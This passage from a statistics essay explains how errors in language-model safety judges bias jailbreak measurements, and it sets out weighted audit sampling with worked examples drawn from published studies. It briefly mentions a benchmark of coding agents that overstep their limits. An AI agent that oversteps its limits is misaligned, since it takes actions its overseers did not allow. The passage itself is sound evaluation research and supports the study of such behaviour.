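The judge overstated harm by 11.1 points for Claude and 4.5 for o1. Equal error rates would be expected to shrink the difference between the models, but the difference is about four times as large with the judge's labels as with the human ones. If people and the judge assessed the same responses, unequal error is the natural explanation. Beyer and colleagues calculate that the difference is significant with the judge's labels (p ≈ 0.004) but not with the human ones (p ≈ 0.38).

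In a larger experiment, Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 models and gave more than five million responses to two judges, the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT. The judges' attack success rates differed by up to 25% for some attacks and up to 24% for some models. The responses had no human labels, so these figures measure disagreement between the judges, not error rates. They point out that when two judges disagree, at least one of them must also disagree with people.

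That is true, but it doesn't show that either judge's error rates changed from one model to the next. Suppose that, for every model, both judges have a false-alarm rate of 5% and their values of J are 0.9 and 0.6. By the formula in the previous section, their results differ by 3 percentage points for a model that is harmful 10% of the time and by 24 points for one that is harmful 80% of the time. The gap grows with prevalence even though neither judge's error rates change. Beyer and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if any of its attempts worked, which adds false alarms for attacks with more attempts.

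The MLCommons benchmark's published error rates for its judge are incompatible with its published results. On 859 responses with human labels, the judge missed 16.4% of the harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. A judge with that false-alarm rate would flag at least 37.9% of responses in any condition, even if none were harmful. In the benchmark, the judge flagged only 11.08% of responses to plain requests and 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks. Its false-alarm rate was therefore at most about 11% in the first condition and 19% in the second.

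The most likely reason is that the labelled responses were harder to judge than those in the benchmark. They came from 15 requests, ten jailbreak attacks and 12 models, while the benchmark used 264 requests and eight models. Most of the labelled responses also had only one human annotator, whose mistakes would count as the judge's.

Maple and colleagues give a single pair of error rates for both conditions. They warn that the errors may vary between conditions and so may not cancel. The benchmark's main result is a rise of 7.57 points from plain requests to jailbreaks. A judge's false-alarm rate that was 8 or 9 points higher on responses to jailbreaks could produce the whole rise by itself.

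### Evidence that error rates can be similar

Most of these figures describe old judges. The HarmBench classifier, which appears in three of the studies, is built on Llama 2, a model from 2023. The other specialised safety judges that Beyer and colleagues, Eiras and colleagues and *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested all date from 2024. A current model may well be less sensitive to style. Even among the older ones, LLaMA Guard 3's miss rate stayed within 2 points of its original value in all three styles that Eiras and colleagues tried. MLCommons keeps the models in its judge secret so that developers can't tune their systems to it, so FAR.AI's judge is the only one here known to be a recent model.

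FAR.AI's judge had similar error rates on the two models that were easiest to jailbreak. It missed 24.7% of the harmful responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro (21 of 85) and 23.0% of those from Grok 4.3 (37 of 161). Its false-alarm rates were 4.6% for Gemini and 3.0% for Grok. Timm and colleagues conclude that the judge's errors don't affect comparisons between models.

The data are also compatible with a sizeable difference, since a 95% interval for the gap in miss rates runs from about −10 to +13 points (arithmetic). The close match also depends on a second round of labelling, in which reviewers rechecked the 84 responses where the judge and the first annotator had disagreed. Before that review, the miss rates were 31.5% for Gemini and 24.5% for Grok, a gap of 7 points.

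The judge's miss rate is unknown for the two most robust models in the audit, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. After the review, the annotators found no successful jailbreaks among 100 randomly chosen responses from each model, so the judge had none to miss. Any treatment that works well creates the same problem.

The human labels still support FAR.AI's ranking, and do so more directly. People found no jailbreaks among 100 random responses from each of these models, so the true rate for each is probably below 4%, however many the judge would have missed. This applies only to the versions that people checked. The published leaderboard ranks Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the audit included only Gemini 3.1 Pro.

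## Why can a single pooled agreement figure mislead?

Researchers who check a judge against human labels often publish one set of figures for all conditions combined. In the invented experiment, combining the two arms gives one confusion matrix for 4,000 responses, with 870 harmful responses flagged, 230 missed, 130 false alarms and 2,770 harmless responses left unflagged. The first column below shows the statistics from that matrix, next to those for each arm.

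| | Pooled | Baseline | Treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 91% | 95% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Sensitivity | 79% | 95% | 60% |
| Specificity | 95.5% | 95% | 96% |
| Precision | 87% | 89% | 83% |
| J | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

A reader would see no reason in the pooled column to doubt the measured fall of 14 points, although the true fall is 5. The pooled sensitivity of 79% is an average of 95% in one arm and 60% in the other, weighted by the number of harmful responses in each, and it is wrong for both. If the judge had the pooled error rates in both arms, it would have measured a fall of 3.7 points (0.75 × 5), so the same pooled figures can occur with very different measured effects.

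Verbal labels for kappa don't help much either. *AdversaBench* (2026), which uses several language-model judges to confirm successful attacks, describes values from 0.6 to 0.8 as moderate agreement and values above 0.8 as strong. On that scale, the pooled kappa and the treated arm's kappa are both moderate, even though the judge misses two in five harmful responses in the treated arm.

### Why checking precision isn't enough

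Some researchers have people read only the responses that the judge flagged, which measures precision. In the invented experiment, precision is 89% in the baseline arm and 83% in the treated arm. About half of that gap arises because harm is rarer in the treated arm. Even with the baseline's error rates, precision there would be 86%. If people checked 100 flagged responses from each arm, a 6-point gap would be about 1.2 times its standard error, and the researchers would probably attribute it to chance (arithmetic).

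Precision does not count the 200 harmful responses that the judge missed in the treated arm. If the judge had made 37 false alarms there instead of 60, its precision would have been 89% in both arms, but its sensitivity would still have been 60% in the treated arm and 95% in the other.

### How kappa depends on prevalence

Computing kappa separately for each arm is better than pooling it, but kappa changes with the amount of harm in an arm even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Some algebra on the definition of kappa shows why:

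kappa = 2 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × J / (1 − chance agreement)

When harm is rare, both the judge and the annotators call most responses harmless, so they would agree most of the time by chance. Little room is left for agreement beyond chance, and a few false alarms use up much of it. For a judge with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, raw agreement is 95% and J is 0.90 at every prevalence, but kappa varies widely (arithmetic):

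| Prevalence | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.90 |
| 30% | 57% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 79% | 0.76 |
| 5% | 86% | 0.63 |
| 2% | 91% | 0.41 |

A safety treatment that cut harm from 30% to 2% would lower this judge's kappa from 0.88 to 0.41 without changing its error rates. A difference in kappa between conditions therefore doesn't prove that the judge's error rates differ. Kappas can also be nearly equal when the error rates are very different. At 5% prevalence, this judge has a kappa of 0.63, almost the same as the 0.62 in the invented treated arm, where it misses 40% of the harm instead of 5%.

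Feinstein and Cicchetti described this combination of high agreement and low kappa in 1990, and it recurs in papers on language-model judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) calls the difference between raw agreement and kappa *kappa deflation*. In the invented experiment, the deflation is 0.07 in the baseline arm and 0.25 in the treated arm.

A low kappa can also be blamed on rarity when the judge itself doesn't work. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, compared a Gemini 3 Flash judge with human annotators. Kappa was 0.85 for violations involving file reading, 0.37 for instruction following, and −0.01 and −0.02 for two kinds of violation that seldom occurred. The published average, 0.30, is close to only one of these. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* attributes the negative scores largely to the rarity of the violations. But the formula above gives kappa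 the same sign as J, so rarity can pull kappa towards zero but not below it. A negative value means that, in the labelled sample, the judge flagged violations no more often than acceptable behaviour.

Suppose annotators find two violations among 200 responses and the judge flags two different responses. Raw agreement is 98%, even though the judge has missed both violations, and kappa is −0.01. Two violations are also far too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity, so it is still unknown whether the judge can detect violations.

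One response to the problem is to replace kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because one label dominates its validation sets by design. It reports raw agreement, Gwet's AC1 and PABAK (prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa) instead. With two classes, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it has the same weakness as raw agreement. When harm is rare, a judge that flags nothing scores very well on both. At 2% prevalence, its PABAK would be 0.96.

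Kappa can also be highest in the condition where the judge's errors most affect the measured attack success rate. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) examines whether its judge's errors depend on the factor that the experiment varies, which few papers do. A human annotator labelled 250 responses from four image conditions. Kappa was highest in the baseline condition (0.68) and lowest in a condition with a relevant distracting image (0.50). The paper estimated how much each condition's attack success rate would change if human labels replaced the judge's. The largest change was in the baseline condition, where the rate rose by 7.2 points. The change in the condition with the lowest kappa was 3.4 points.

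The conditions stayed in the same order when human labels were used, and the paper concludes that judge error doesn't alter its findings. That seems fair for the order, but less so for the size of the differences. In a third condition, which used a random distracting image, the rate would fall by 3.4 points, so its distance from the baseline would change by a calculated 10.6 points.

### The case for Youden's J

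If researchers must reduce a confusion matrix to one number, Youden's J is a better choice than precision, the F1 score, raw agreement or kappa. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) sets three requirements for a number used to choose between judges. It should not change with the share of harmful responses in the labelled set, it should not depend on which class counts as "positive", and it should reflect performance on both classes. Precision fails the first two, as does the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and ignores harmless responses that the judge correctly left unflagged. Raw agreement and kappa fail the first. J meets all three. Also, if a judge's error rates are the same for each model, the measured difference between models is the true difference multiplied by J.

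For publication, Collot and colleagues recommend *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity. It ranks judges in the same order as J, and readers may find its scale from 0 to 1 more familiar.

One of their examples compares two judges on 1,000 labelled responses, of which 83 are violations:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged (of 83) | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms (of 917) | 133 | 69 |
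| Raw agreement | 85% | 90% |
| Kappa (arithmetic) | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Raw agreement and kappa are higher for judge B, but J is higher for judge A. Collot and colleagues conclude that A is the better judge because it preserves more of any true difference between models. But A's extra false alarms also add noise to its results. For a small difference between two models near this prevalence, the two judges' ratios of expected difference to standard error are within 1% of each other (arithmetic). Judge A is therefore better for estimating the size of a difference but has almost no advantage in detecting a small one.

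Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, each with random error rates. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that best ranked five models in 75% of cases, against 68% for raw agreement and 62% for F1. Each simulated judge had the same error rates on every model, so the simulation leaves out differential error. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes stable error rates across the models compared, and they advise researchers to inspect the confusion matrix as well. In the invented experiment, a pooled J of 0.75 is no safer than a pooled kappa of 0.77. A correction with pooled error rates would divide the measured fall of 14 points by J, giving 19 points, which is even further from the true fall of 5.

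### One matrix for two conditions

A recent defence paper shows how a careful audit can stop one step short. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, present a defence for language models that accept speech. It changes a model's internal activations while it responds, so that it refuses harmful spoken requests more often. To test their judge, they had annotators label 500 responses from five models, with and without the defence, without knowing which was which. They published one matrix:

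| | Human label: unsafe | Human label: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: unsafe** | 183 | 43 |
| **Judge: safe** | 3 | 271 |

Raw agreement is 90.8% and kappa is 0.81, while sensitivity works out to 98.4% and specificity to 86.3%. In all 43 false alarms, the response begins with a clear refusal and continues with harmless material on the same subject, such as an explanation of why the request is dangerous. Lin and colleagues reason that the judge almost always errs by overstating harm, so their attack success rates are upper bounds and the defence's improvement is "if anything, *under-estimated*".

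The second conclusion follows if the error rates are the same with and without the defence. J is then 0.85 in both conditions, and the measured improvement is about 85% of the true improvement. The upper bounds alone don't establish this conclusion. If the judge overstates harm more without the defence than with it, it also overstates the improvement.

The matrix is compatible with both possibilities. Suppose each condition supplied 250 of the labelled responses, with 120 truly unsafe responses in the undefended condition and 66 in the defended one. Suppose also that the judge missed two of the unsafe responses in the undefended condition and one in the defended condition. The true unsafe rate is then 21.6 percentage points lower in the defended condition.

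| Hypothetical split of the 43 false alarms | Flagged, undefended | Flagged, defended | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 undefended, 25 defended (equal rates) | 54.4% | 36.0% | 18.4 points |
| 36 undefended, 7 defended | 61.6% | 28.8% | 32.8 points |

Both rows add up to the published matrix, so they have the same agreement and kappa. The judge understates the improvement from the defence in the first row and overstates it by half in the second. With these numbers, the judge overstates the improvement if at least 23 of the 43 false alarms come from the undefended condition.

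Lin and colleagues may still be right. The false alarms are all refusals with something added, and the defence makes refusals more common, so false alarms could well be more frequent in the defended condition. Whether they are right hardly matters for their largest effects. On one benchmark, the attack success rate measured by the judge fell from 51.6% to 10.8% for Qwen2-Audio. False alarms alone could produce that drop only if their rate differed by at least 40 points between conditions. For Qwen3-Omni, the attack success rate fell from 7.2% to 5.2%, and a difference of just over two points in the false-alarm rate could produce that drop.

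As with the MLCommons judge, the published false-alarm rate (here 13.7%) is too high to fit some of the results, because the judge flagged less than 13.7% of Qwen3-Omni's responses in both conditions. The judge flagged 45% of the labelled sample, which is probably a higher share than it flagged in the experiments. Splitting the 500 existing labels by condition would show how many of the 43 false alarms came from each condition, without new labelling.

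### Error rates with the wrong denominator

Published error rates can also mislead because papers divide by different totals. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) sent harmful requests to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus in English and Hausa. The requests were phrased as questions about the past, present or future, or as a mixture of times. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the 1,440 responses, and two experts labelled 270 of them. The judge matched the human label on 234 of the 270. Said and Sani report a precision of 94.4%, a "false positive rate" of 3.7% and a "false negative rate" of 9.6%, and take these to mean that the judge is rarely too strict but misses one violation in ten.

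A false-negative rate normally means the share of truly harmful responses that the judge misses. The paper gives the number of misses as 26, and 26 is 9.6% of all 270 responses. The remaining 10 disagreements are 3.7% of 270. Both figures therefore appear to be shares of the whole sample. With 10 false alarms, a precision of 94.4% requires between 167 and 170 correctly flagged responses. The table that uses 167 is:

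| | Human label: harmful | Human label: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: flagged** | 167 | 10 | 177 |
| **Judge: unflagged** | 26 | 67 | 93 |
| **Total** | 193 | 77 | 270 |

The conventional false-alarm rate is then 10/77, or 13.0%, and the miss rate is 26/193, or 13.5%. Both rates also fall between 13.0% and 13.5% in the other three possible tables. So the judge is about equally likely to err on harmless and harmful responses. It made more misses than false alarms because 71% of the sample was harmful. The rebuilt table also has a kappa of 0.692, exactly the value the paper gives for agreement between its two experts, so the paper's figure probably measures agreement between the judge and the human labels instead.

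Said and Sani treat their attack success rates as lower bounds because the judge's misses outnumber its false alarms. But the judge misses about 13% of harmful responses and wrongly flags about 13% of harmless ones, so it understates harm only where more than about half of the responses are harmful. It flagged 84.4% of responses to past-tense requests and 42.8% of responses to future-tense ones. If its error rates were the same for both, it understated harm for the past tense and slightly overstated it for the future tense.

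The judge's errors may have differed across models. When GPT-4o also judged a subset of 150 responses, both it and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 40% of Claude's responses as safe, but GPT-4o rated 18% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses as safe, compared with 26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the subset was divided evenly among the models, that gap is a net difference of four responses, which is weak evidence that Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured a related model.

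### When pooled figures are enough

Pooled figures have the advantage of using every label. Suppose the researchers in the invented experiment audit 200 random responses from each arm, and the counts happen to match the true proportions. The treated arm then has 50 harmful responses, which give its sensitivity a 95% interval of 46% to 72%. Pooling both arms gives 110 harmful responses and an interval of 71% to 86%. The pooled interval is much narrower, but it contains neither arm's true sensitivity.

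The extra precision is useful if researchers want only one overall rate, such as the share of harmful responses in a service's monthly output. In the invented experiment, the judge flags 25% of all responses, and correcting that figure with the pooled sensitivity and specificity recovers the true overall rate of 27.5%. This requires the labelled sample to contain the arms in the same proportions as the full set of responses.

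Pooling is also reasonable if researchers have compared the arms and found that their error rates are close. The lack of a significant difference is not enough to show this, because a small audit will often miss a real difference. The confidence interval for the difference should exclude any gap large enough to change the experiment's conclusion. If it does, pooling the arms gives more precise estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

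Sometimes researchers have too few labels to compare the judge's error rates between arms, so they must assume the rates are equal. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) uses one pair of error rates for every group to test how judge error might change its estimates of how often models disclose that they are AI, and it describes the results as conditional on that assumption. It also warns that the judge's predictions influenced which responses people labelled, so the error rates may not hold for the full set.

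### What to report for each arm

A paper that compares two arms should print the four counts and the error rates for each arm. For the audit of 200 responses per arm, the table would look like this, with 95% intervals in brackets (arithmetic, using Wilson's method for single shares and Newcombe's for differences):

| | Baseline | Treated | Treated minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses in the experiment | 2,000 | 2,000 | |
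| Share flagged | 32% | 18% | −14 points (−17 to −11) |
| Responses labelled | 200 | 200 | |
| Harmful, flagged | 57 | 30 | |
| Harmful, unflagged | 3 | 20 | |
| Harmless, flagged | 7 | 6 | |
| Harmless, unflagged | 133 | 144 | |
| Sensitivity | 95% (86 to 98) | 60% (46 to 72) | −35 points (−49 to −20) |
| Specificity | 95% (90 to 98) | 96% (92 to 98) | +1 point (−4 to +6) |
| J | 0.90 (0.80 to 0.94) | 0.56 (0.41 to 0.69) | −0.34 (−0.49 to −0.18) |

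The last column matters most for the comparison. Even with only 200 labels per arm, it shows a sensitivity loss of at least 20 points, enough to cast doubt on the measured fall. The specificity row gives only limited reassurance, because its interval still allows a difference of several points in either direction. The caption should define each rate by its denominator, which would have prevented the confusion over the 3.7% and 9.6% above.

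These intervals assume that the labelled responses are independent. If several come from the same prompt, the judge tends to get them right or wrong together, and the intervals are too narrow. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends intervals clustered by question, which treat all responses to one question as a group. It also gives separate error rates for each line of the judge's checklist, so that researchers can see which lines to rewrite. In a safety experiment, the same breakdown within each arm could show whether one part of the judge's definition of harm, such as the treatment of warnings, accounts for most of the lost sensitivity.

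## Which responses should the annotators see?

In both the baseline arm and the treated arm, the annotators should see a random sample of the responses that the judge flagged and another of the responses that it didn't flag. The unflagged responses are worth paying to annotate, even though nearly all of them are harmless, because they include all of the judge's misses.

### Drawing the sample

Researchers have to fix the judge's model version, prompt and threshold before they draw the sample. The judge's verdicts define the groups they sample from, so lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 afterwards would turn some unflagged responses into flagged ones, and the sample would no longer match its groups. Researchers should also use the verdicts recorded during the experiment, because a language model may answer differently when rerun. *Dear Algo* (2026) audited a judge that rates relevance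 in a search and recommendation system, and it locked the judge and sampled from the logged verdicts.

The audit sample must exclude responses used to tune the judge. If researchers rewrote the judge's prompt until it got 100 responses right, its accuracy on those 100 will be higher than on new ones. This can also distort a comparison between arms. Suppose the researchers tuned the judge on baseline responses, which usually exist first, and then included those responses in the audit. The judge's measured accuracy would rise in the baseline arm only, creating a difference between the arms that came from the tuning. The safest rule is to exclude every response, in both arms, to any prompt whose responses were used for tuning. If researchers revise the judge because of the audit's results, they need new labels to measure the revised version.

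The next step is to list every remaining response in each arm, with the same exclusions as the headline result. If the experiment drops incoherent responses, for example, the list should too. In the invented experiment, suppose the researchers tuned the judge on other prompts, so all 2,000 responses in each arm are eligible. The judge flagged 640 in the baseline arm and 360 in the treated arm, leaving 1,360 and 1,640 unflagged.

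The researchers then draw 200 responses at random from each of the four groups and record the probability of selection, which is 200/640, or about 31%, for a flagged baseline response. The inverse of that probability is the response's *weight*. Here the weight is 3.2, so each labelled response represents 3.2 responses in its group.

The draw has to be random because labels alone reveal very little about the responses that nobody read. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes this point with bounds that assume nothing about how the researchers chose which responses to label. If annotators find 4 harmful responses among 200 unflagged baseline ones, the other 1,160 could all be harmless or all be harmful, so the judge could have missed anywhere from 4 to 1,164. With a random draw, the 2% found in the sample is a fair estimate for all 1,360.

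Statisticians call the general design *two-phase sampling*. Researchers collect cheap data on everyone in the first phase and expensive data on a subset in the second, as *Optimal Two‐Phase Sampling Designs for Generalized Raking Estimators* explains for health records. Here the judge's verdicts are the cheap data and the human labels the expensive data.

### Verification bias

If annotators read only flagged responses, as they did for *A Coin Flip for Safety*, researchers can calculate precision but not sensitivity or specificity, because the sample contains no misses and no correctly unflagged responses. Calculating those two rates from the sample anyway would give every judge a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

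Medical researchers have a milder version of the same problem, which they call *verification bias*. It arises when a test's result affects who gets the definitive check, as when doctors send mainly patients with abnormal scans for a biopsy. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with a hypothetical screening programme for 500 patients:

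| | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abnormal scan** | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| **Normal scan** | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan was abnormal for 50 of the 55 with cancer and normal for 35 of the 60 without it, a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, cancer is as common in those who had no biopsy as in those who did. On that assumption, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans have cancer, as do 50 of the 400 with normal scans. Sensitivity is then 67/117, or 57%, and specificity is 350/383, or 91%, so the scan misses many cancers and raises few false alarms, the opposite of what the biopsied patients alone suggested.

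The mistake used to be common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of them, and a later review of 112 studies that found it in 54%.

The correction works only if nothing except the judge's verdict affected which responses the annotators saw. A random draw within each group guarantees this. If researchers picked unflagged responses that looked suspicious, they would find a higher rate of misses than in a random sample and underestimate the judge's sensitivity.

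The safety benchmark *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) used two judges, a keyword-matching program and a language model, on 8,559 responses to prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks. People reviewed 1,413 of the responses, mostly because the judges disagreed. Among the 1,378 reviewed responses with complete labels, the reviewers overturned the program's verdict 905 times and the language model's 359 times. The published agreement with the final labels is 89.4% for the program and 95.8% for the language model.

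Those two figures result exactly from counting every response that nobody reviewed as correctly labelled, since 905 and 359 are 10.6% and 4.2% of the 8,558 responses with both verdicts. When both judges made the same mistake, the response usually went unread and its label was counted as correct. The language model is still clearly the better judge, because the two gave the same answers on the unread responses and so made the same errors there. Its true agreement with people is probably below 95.8%, but estimating it would require people to review a random sample of the unread responses.

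Annotators also need to check unflagged responses as thoroughly as flagged ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. An audit would have this problem if two annotators discussed each flagged response but only one skimmed the unflagged ones.

### The weighted formulas

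For one arm, let F be the number of flagged responses and U the number of unflagged ones. Let *a* be the share of labelled flagged responses that are harmful, and *b* the share of labelled unflagged responses that are harmful. Then:

sensitivity = F × a / (F × a + U × b)

specificity = U × (1 − b) / (U × (1 − b) + F × (1 − a))

F × a is the estimated number of harmful responses that the judge flagged, and U × b is the estimated number that it missed. The formulas are the Begg–Greenes correction for a single test. Multiplying each count in the sample by its weight gives the same result. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* describes this as inverse probability weighting.

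In the invented experiment, the audit of 800 responses gives these counts:

| Group | Responses | Labelled | Weight | Harmful among labelled | Estimated harmful in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, flagged | 640 | 200 | 3.2 | 178 | 569.6 |
| Baseline, unflagged | 1,360 | 200 | 6.8 | 4 | 27.2 |
| Treated, flagged | 360 | 200 | 1.8 | 167 | 300.6 |
| Treated, unflagged | 1,640 | 200 | 8.2 | 24 | 196.8 |

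For the treated arm, sensitivity is 300.6/(300.6 + 196.8), or 60%. Someone who forgot the weights would calculate 167/(167 + 24), or 87%. The full comparison is (arithmetic):

| | Baseline | Treated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, unweighted | 98% | 87% | 10 points |
| Sensitivity, weighted | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| Specificity, unweighted | 90% | 84% | 6 points |
| Specificity, weighted | 95% | 96% | −1 point |

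Without weights, most of the real gap in sensitivity disappears and a false gap in specificity appears. The unweighted calculation treats flagged and unflagged responses as equally common, but the judge flagged only 18% of responses in the treated arm. In that arm, each unflagged label represents 4.6 times as many responses as each flagged label (8.2/1.8), compared with 2.1 times in the baseline arm. The imbalance is worse in the arm where the judge flags a smaller share of responses, which is usually the treated arm in a safety experiment.

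Precision can be calculated without weights because, as *Dear Algo* notes, it depends only on the flagged group, where every response has the same weight. Here, precision in the baseline arm is 178/200, or 89%.

Researchers have to measure the share of misses among unflagged responses separately in each arm, even though reusing one arm's figure would take fewer labels. That share changes with prevalence, like precision, as Nouri and colleagues point out. In the invented experiment, applying the baseline's 2% to the treated arm would give 33 misses instead of about 200, and a sensitivity of 90% (arithmetic).

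Weights don't solve the problem of having very few misses to count. In Cronin and Vickers's hypothetical screening programme, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 patients with normal scans would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also looked at a published study of a cervical cancer test in which 122 of 435 participants had the definitive check. It found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have lowered that to 70%. The estimate was much steadier in a study of heart scans with 32 missed cases, where finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed the sensitivity of 65% by only 3 points.

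The estimate for the invented baseline arm is less fragile than the cervical study's, but it still depends on four misses. By chance, the same draw could easily have found one to nine misses, for a sensitivity between 99% and 90% (arithmetic). The example divides the labels equally between the groups for simplicity, which isn't necessarily the best way to use them.

### Misses among job postings

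Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, describes in detail what a check of flagged records can miss. Qwen 2.5, a language model with 7 billion parameters, read 35,618 LinkedIn job postings and flagged those it took to be fully remote. Farahat used these labels to estimate how much more remote jobs pay, so the label is the treatment and pay is the outcome. A safety judge's label is instead the outcome. The formulas for the bias therefore differ, but the sampling problem is the same.

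Employers had marked 4,787 of the postings as remote. By those marks, the model wrongly flagged about 300 of the other 30,831 postings (just under 1%) and missed 2,637 of the remote ones (55%). Anyone who read a sample of the flagged postings would have been impressed, because about 95% of them were remote according to their own text. Most of the apparent false alarms were remote jobs that the employer had failed to mark.

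But the pay gap estimated from the model's labels was 0.086 on a logarithmic scale, or about 9%. After correction it was about 0.14, or 15%, so the uncorrected estimate was nearly 40% too low. The misses caused the error. When Farahat removed only the false alarms from the labels, the estimate fell to 0.077, but when he removed only the misses, it rose to 0.153, close to the 0.150 from the employers' marks.

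The number of misses explains only about a third of the error, and the rest comes from which jobs the model missed. It tended to catch short postings that announced remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once, further down. Long postings are usually for better-paid jobs. A safety judge could fail in much the same way on long, hedged responses.

The 55% depends on taking the employers' marks as the truth. Only about 27% of the missed postings stated that the job was remote, and about half did not mention remote work, so no reader could have classified that half with confidence. The corrected pay gap is almost the same however these postings are treated (0.136 or 0.138), but its 95% interval is wide, about 0.08 to 0.19, and just includes the uncorrected estimate. The close match with the employers' marks is better evidence of the bias than the audit's interval.

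Farahat's sampling design has more groups than the four above. He divided the postings into ten cells by how likely the model was to flag a posting, given its industry, experience level and type of work, and then split each cell into flagged and unflagged postings. A simple random sample of 250 postings would have contained only about 18 misses, spread over all ten cells. His audit covered 650 postings in several waves, each selected with a known probability.

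The hardest postings to audit were a pool of about 28,500 that the model had not flagged and that contained no keyword for remote work. Early in the audit, each posting read from this pool represented about 300 others, so finding one remote job would have added about 300 to the estimated number of misses. The model had flagged only 2,450 postings in total. Farahat therefore read more of the pool. The audit eventually covered 336 of its postings, and none was remote, which puts the share of remote jobs in the pool below 0.9%.

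### A weighted audit of a jailbreak judge

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used a weighted audit in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, which tested whether the same jailbreaks work on models trained on the same data from different random starting points. Their judge, WildGuard, classified each response as a refusal or not, so the audit measures errors in identifying refusals, not harmful content.

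Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from 15 models. They had grouped the responses by model, by the source of the prompt, by whether WildGuard agreed with another judge, Qwen3Guard, and by signs that a response was hard to classify. The two judges disagreed on 40% of the sample, a much higher rate than across all responses. WildGuard was right about 40% of the time on those responses and more than 90% of the time on the rest. Its accuracy was 75.8% on the unweighted sample and 88.0% after weighting to correct for the extra disagreements.

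The researchers had decided in advance to replace WildGuard and relabel every response if its accuracy fell below 75% on any model. Its unweighted accuracy was below that threshold on six of the 15 models, but its weighted accuracy was not below it on any. They had switched to weighted accuracy before any labels existed, so the results could not have influenced that decision.

The pass was still narrow. For each of two models, changing only the label with the largest weight would have lowered accuracy below 75%. The lowest accuracy for any model was 78%, with a 95% interval from 60% to 95%.

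In another audit, Chang and colleagues checked WildGuard on 400 responses that a larger set of models gave to jailbreak prompts, and published separate weighted figures for misses and false alarms. WildGuard classified 54.9% of responses as non-refusals, while people classified 29.7% that way. Its sensitivity to non-refusals was 97.7%, and these figures imply a specificity of about 63%. Nearly all its errors were false alarms, the reverse of Farahat's case. Annotators would have found most of the errors by reading only the responses WildGuard flagged as non-refusals, but the researchers needed labels on the unflagged responses as well to know that.

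### Shared prompts and repeated responses

An audit is easier to interpret if both arms answered the same prompts, as in the invented experiment. Otherwise, the judge's error rates could differ between arms just because one arm received prompts that were harder to judge.

Chang and colleagues labelled another set of responses that has this advantage, since four models each answered the same 100 jailbreak prompts three times. WildGuard gave two of the models the same non-refusal rate, 49.3%, but the human labels put the rates at 26.7% for the first and 33.9% for the second. WildGuard's false-alarm rate works out to about 32% for the first model and 25% for the second (arithmetic), and this gap hid the difference between the models. Both models answered the same prompts, so the prompts can't explain the gap, but with only 100 of them, chance might.

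Researchers can also sample prompts instead of single responses and label both arms' responses to each. Comparing the judge's errors within these pairs removes some of the noise that comes from some requests being harder than others. The prompts then fall into four groups, depending on whether the judge flagged the response in both arms, only the baseline arm, only the treated arm, or neither. *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing*, a cervical screening study in India, similarly grouped women by the eight possible combinations of results on three tests. It then weighted the women who had a tissue diagnosis to represent all 2,331 participants.

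Many experiments collect several responses to each prompt. The judge tends to get these right or wrong together, so 20 labels on one prompt provide much less information than 20 labels on different prompts. Auditors can instead draw at most one response per prompt from each group, but this changes each response's chance of being selected. If one prompt has ten flagged responses and another has only one, each of the ten is a tenth as likely to be selected as the single one, so it must be given ten times the weight.

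Researchers can instead draw from the full list and accept some repeats. Either way, they should calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts with all their labelled responses, as Chang and colleagues did for their 100 prompts.

If an experiment counts a prompt as broken when any attempt succeeds, the researchers have to sample and label whole prompts. For a prompt that the judge didn't flag, annotators must read attempts until they find a harmful one or run out, which is rarely practical with hundreds of attempts per prompt. Researchers can audit single responses instead, but the error rates will then apply to responses and not to the published result, which counts prompts.

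### Oversampling near the threshold

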